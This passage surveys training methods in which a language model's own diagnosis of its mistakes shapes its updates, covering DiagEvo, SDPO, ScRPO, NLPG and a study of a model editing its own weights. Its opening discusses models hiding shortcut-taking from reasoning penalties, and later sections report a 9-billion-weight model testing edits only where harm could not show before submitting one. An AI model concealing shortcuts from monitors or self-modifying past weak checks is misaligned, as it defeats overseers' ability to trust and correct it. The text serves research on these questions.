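Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In the example, a penalty of 0.8 for taking the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it, would make the shortcut worth 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 compared with an honest attempt, whatever the value of m. Mentioning the shortcut would then not reduce the reward. But to apply that penalty, engineers need a way to detect shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

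## Can a model's own diagnosis be made to direct its training?

A model's diagnosis can affect an update if engineers include it in the calculation. FAULT, for example, turns a model's list of its own mistakes into penalties. Engineers can also use a diagnosis to choose the training data, set the target for each word, or decide which words to train on. Other methods don't use gradient descent and instead let a model rewrite its instructions or edit its own weights.

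### Choosing what to practise

Lampinen and colleagues added a model's inferences to its training data. A diagnosis can similarly guide the choice of data. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) train one model, the solver, on maths questions written by another, the challenger. The questions come without answers, so the solver attempts each one several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then rewards new attempts that agree with the label.

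Their method, DiagEvo, adds a third model, the diagnostician. It compares a failed attempt with one that agreed with the label and describes the earliest difference in their reasoning. One question was

log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3

Two attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one included the check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out 3 − 2√3. The diagnostician recorded the cause as a missing domain check, and the challenger began writing questions that need one. One was to find the sum of the solutions of √(x + 6) = x. The solver at first accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. Later it put −2 back into the equation, rejected it, and answered 3. The challenger stops targeting a cause once the solver's answers to such questions agree with each other at least 70% of the time on average.

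The average score of a solver with 8 billion weights on five maths tests rose from 63.4% to 72.3%. When the challenger wrote questions without diagnoses, the average reached 69.5%, so the diagnoses added about 3 points. The quality of the diagnostician mattered less, since replacing the usual 4-billion-weight model with a 235-billion-weight one added only 1 point.

A separate model that never trains makes the diagnosis, so it is not strictly the solver's own. Nothing checks the diagnosis against the truth. If most attempts share a mistake, DiagEvo treats the right answer as the failure and looks for a fault in sound reasoning. After five rounds, the solver's majority answer was right on only 75% of a sample of 200 questions with human-verified answers. A wrong diagnosis does limited harm, since it mostly leads to practice on a skill that didn't need it, but a wrong label does more because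 it rewards the wrong answer.

Another check is whether the training helped. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and then trains on it. The updated model's test score becomes the reward for writing better material. This rewards useful material whether or not it is true.

### Training towards a better-informed version of the same model

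A diagnosis can also set the targets. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The teacher has the same weights but sees extra information. Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A program tests the answer and returns a report, such as an error message with a line number.
3. The computer runs the model over its original answer again, this time with the report in the prompt, and records the probability of every possible next token. The model writes nothing new.
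4. Gradient descent moves the probabilities the model gives without the report towards those it gave with the report.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the probabilities after the letter n are as follows.

| Next token | Without the feedback (p) | With the feedback (q) | log(q/p) |
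|---|---|---|---|
| + 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
| closing bracket | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |

The last column plays the part of the advantage. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but here each token has its own, and it is zero wherever the feedback makes no difference. The loss at each position is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible tokens. With two options, its gradient pushes the logit for "+ 1" down with a strength of

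0.9 × 0.1 × (1.50 + 2.08) = 0.32

Hübotter and colleagues treat q as a constant during the backward pass. Otherwise gradient descent could also close the gap by moving q towards p, which would train the model to ignore the feedback. In the example, the derivative for the teacher's "+ 1" logit is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so gradient descent would push that logit up more than twice as strongly as it pushes to correct the mistake. Because both changes lower the loss, engineers have to rule out the one that discards the diagnosis.

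On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-weight model's score to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many sampled answers, and its advantage grew with model size. In tasks that return only a reward, Hübotter and colleagues used a successful attempt as the feedback for failed ones. SDPO then averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on biology questions.

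SDPO can also learn from a group of answers that all failed, because it can use an error report without a successful answer to compare against. On very hard programming questions, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The report comes from running the program, so it is usually true, but no step checks how the model interprets it. Suppose the function should include n, but a faulty test reports that it shouldn't. If the probabilities are the same as in the table, the update is also the same and pushes the model away from the right answer with a strength of 0.32.

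True feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied a version of SDPO to writing programs for graphics processors, using a model with 120 billion weights. The model scored 26.3% with error reports and 30.4% without them, and it did better without them in all three runs. The paper suggests that a model of this size may already have the information in the reports.

### Does the informed model find the mistake?

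SDPO assumes that the extra information changes the model's probabilities in the right places. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on failed attempts at logic puzzles and competition maths. One language model marked the sentences that contained mistakes, and two others had to agree. Maniparambil and colleagues then compared the change in probabilities just after the first mistake with the change after correct sentences in the same attempt.

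The table shows the range over three problem sets for Qwen3-1.7B, in standard deviations. A useful teacher would have a positive number in the second column, meaning it reacts most at the mistake, and a negative number in the third, meaning it makes the mistaken words less likely.

| Extra text in the prompt | Reaction at the mistake | Probability of the model's own words there |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
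| A critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |

With the correct solution in its prompt, the model hardly reacted to its mistakes. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find a mistake, the model has to search for it by comparing the attempt with the solution step by step. Writing a critique requires that search, but predicting the next token doesn't. With a good critique in the prompt, the same model reacted strongly. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the most likely next token at 24% of positions after a mistake, compared with 8% after correct sentences.

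The small model was poor at critiquing its own work. Even when given the correct solution, its critique pointed to within five sentences of a real mistake in only 18–21% of failed attempts, compared with 57–67% for GPT-5.2. Some critiques missed the mistake because they misquoted the attempt. An Olmo model with 32 billion weights got a clearer signal from its own critiques, between +0.40 and +0.54, but GPT-5.2's critiques still worked better. So a model's own diagnosis can supply useful targets, but a small model often fails to diagnose its mistakes correctly. SDPO may work well on programs because an error message that identifies the faulty line leaves the model less to find.

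The teacher also has to continue from the student's text, mistakes included. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrupted a growing share of that text and measured how often the teacher predicted the right next token. The teacher's accuracy fell from 80.4% with clean text to 3.8% with fully corrupted text. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the further a failed attempt had gone, the less often the teacher could finish it correctly. Its method therefore trains on all of a successful attempt but only the beginning of a failed one.

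The teacher's extra information can also leak into the targets. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), an informed teacher continued from points where it disagreed with the student, and some continuations mentioned the private notes in the teacher's prompt. A student trained towards such text would learn to refer to notes it doesn't have.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the teacher reliably pushes towards success on failed attempts but gives a noisy signal on correct ones. This result need not contradict Maniparambil and colleagues, because a teacher could favour better next steps without reacting to the mistake itself. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones, where each seems strongest.

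Some methods try to check the teacher instead of assuming that it is right. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes one, GATES, which samples several of the teacher's answers and relies on their agreement. As in DiagEvo, this fails when the samples share a mistake.

### Training only the analysis

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to diagnose its mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, start with ordinary GRPO and save the model's wrong answers to questions it gets right between a third and two-thirds of the time. Every five training steps, they show the model some of these answers, tell it they are wrong, and ask for an analysis followed by a corrected solution. The reward is 1 if the new answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The update applies only to the words of the analysis.

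Here the model writes its analysis before submitting an answer, so the analysis can affect the reward. In the multiplication example from the previous section, the model explained its mistake after submitting 398, so the explanation couldn't. If the model now writes in its analysis that 17 × 4 is 68 and then submits 408, the words of the analysis get a positive advantage.

The table gives average scores on five maths tests for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

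| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8 | 74.6 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| ScRPO, updating every word | 63.4 | 76.1 |
| ScRPO, updating only the analysis | 64.8 | 77.8 |

Restricting the update to the analysis raised the smaller model's score by 1.4 points and the larger model's by 1.7. Without this restriction, the larger model did slightly worse than with GRPO. The test questions didn't include a wrong attempt to analyse, so some of what the models learned from analysing mistakes must have carried over to solving new problems. But they remained unreliable at correcting themselves. At its best during training, the larger model fixed about 32% of the saved mistakes, up from 15%.

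The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a correct analysis loses credit if the model then makes an arithmetic error. Correct analyses should earn more reward on average, to the extent that they make a correct answer more likely. ScRPO is the reverse of FAULT, because the final answer directs the update and the update changes the diagnosis.

### Corrections written as instructions

Some methods rewrite the instructions in a model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. TextGrad, from 2025, applied the idea of backpropagation to written feedback. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on TextGrad to improve agents that make several model calls in a row. For example, the first call might write a search query, the next summarise the results, and the last answer the question.

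When the answer is wrong, a language model acting as critic works backward from the last call to the first. It writes down what each call should have done differently, then passes feedback to the calls that supplied its input. Backpropagation goes through a network's layers in the same reverse order, so Liu and colleagues call these corrections "natural-language policy gradients", though they state that the corrections are not numerical derivatives.

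A small enough step against a non-zero gradient always lowers the loss. A written correction has no such guarantee, but it can refer to the content of the mistake. In one case, an agent answered "musician" when the question called for "guitarist". An instruction to be specific changed its search query and corrected the answer, although the agent found all the necessary documents both times.

Because a correction may be wrong, NLPG favours those supported by several separate failures. It adopts new instructions only if they raise scores on held-out questions without causing too many new errors. NLPG raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's average score over three tasks from 38.2% to 59.0%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO and 51.1% for the best earlier method for improving instructions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, NLPG reached 63.3% and TextGrad 52.9%. Removing the written corrections lowered the score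 on one task by 5.3 points. These gains last only while the instructions are in the prompt.

### Editing the weights without gradients

A model can also use its diagnosis to edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, sessions to improve its own maths. It started each session with its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could write Python code to read and replace its weights, inspect its activations on texts of its choice, and compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems, but the software blocked gradients and optimizers. Each session lasted up to three hours and allowed 20 requests to run the model, each covering many answers.

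When the model settled on an edit, the software tested it once on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't see. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit. Fan and colleagues ran eight such sessions, each starting from the original weights, and tested the submitted edits on another 490 problems.

| Session | Decision | Change in accuracy on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
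| 1 | Submitted | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
| 2 | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Withdrew after its own tests rejected every edit | |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the test on reserved problems | |
| 8 | Submitted | +6.6 points |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. An edit with no effect would produce a gain this large less than once in 100,000 times, so picking the best of eight sessions can't explain it. However, the edited model was compared only with the unedited one, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have gained more. Each session also started afresh instead of building on the others.

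The model's diagnosis was that it often hit the length limit before finishing, while nearly all of its finished answers were right. In session 8 it raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text. According to the model's explanation, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy rose by about the same amount. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish its reasoning rather than taught it new mathematics.

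The tests contributed as much as the diagnosis. In an earlier session, the model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and edited the late layers, where they differed most. Its tests showed that most of these edits made it worse. It finally chose a small change to layer 8, which raised its score on the unseen problems by 1.1 points. This is still trial and error, but the trials are far better chosen than those of an evolution strategy, which makes random changes.

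Smaller models from the same family failed, in sessions that had no test on reserved problems:

- **2 billion weights:** About 90% of its code runs failed, and it made no edit. It described itself as a text model without actual weights to change.
- **4 billion weights:** In all 17 of its comparisons, the original model solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. It kept adding edits anyway, and withdrew them only at the end.
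- **9 billion weights:** It mostly added random noise, and tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted its edit, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is limited, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights.

A natural failure may have no simple cause in the weights, so Fan and colleagues also created a failure that had one. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with strong random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median, and found a ratio of 1,397 in one matrix and at most about 162 in every other.

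The model capped the extreme weights in that matrix, and accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its diagnosis also wrongly described the damage as widespread, and it capped weights in 19 healthy matrices too. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the false part of the diagnosis lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's tests did not reveal this error because the whole edit still greatly improved on the damaged copy. The three smaller models did not repair any of the damaged copies of themselves that they were given.

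### What gradient descent does with a diagnosis

DiagEvo, SDPO and ScRPO show that gradient descent can use a model's understanding indirectly. We can write the loss as L(w, c), where w is the weights and c is what the diagnosis contributes, such as a choice of question, a target probability or the text of an analysis. Changing c changes the loss and therefore the update. But gradient descent differentiates with respect to w and treats c as fixed, as it does a label, so the calculation is equally correct whether the diagnosis is true or false.

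SDPO is the hardest case for the claim that gradient descent can't use a model's understanding. The model interprets an error message, and that interpretation sets the target for every token. A defender of the claim can reply that the interpretation happens in a forward pass, before backpropagation, and that a misreading would have changed the weights just as readily. The disagreement is then about whether "gradient descent" includes the procedure that builds the loss or only the update computed from that loss.

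Wrong diagnoses can also build up when the model that makes them is the one in training, because each update changes the next diagnosis. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) compares two ways of handling this. OPSD, a related method, keeps the teacher's weights fixed at their starting values, while SDPO lets them change within limits, for example by averaging the student's weights over many steps. Fixing the teacher's weights prevents it from picking up the student's new mistakes, but also from getting better at finding them.
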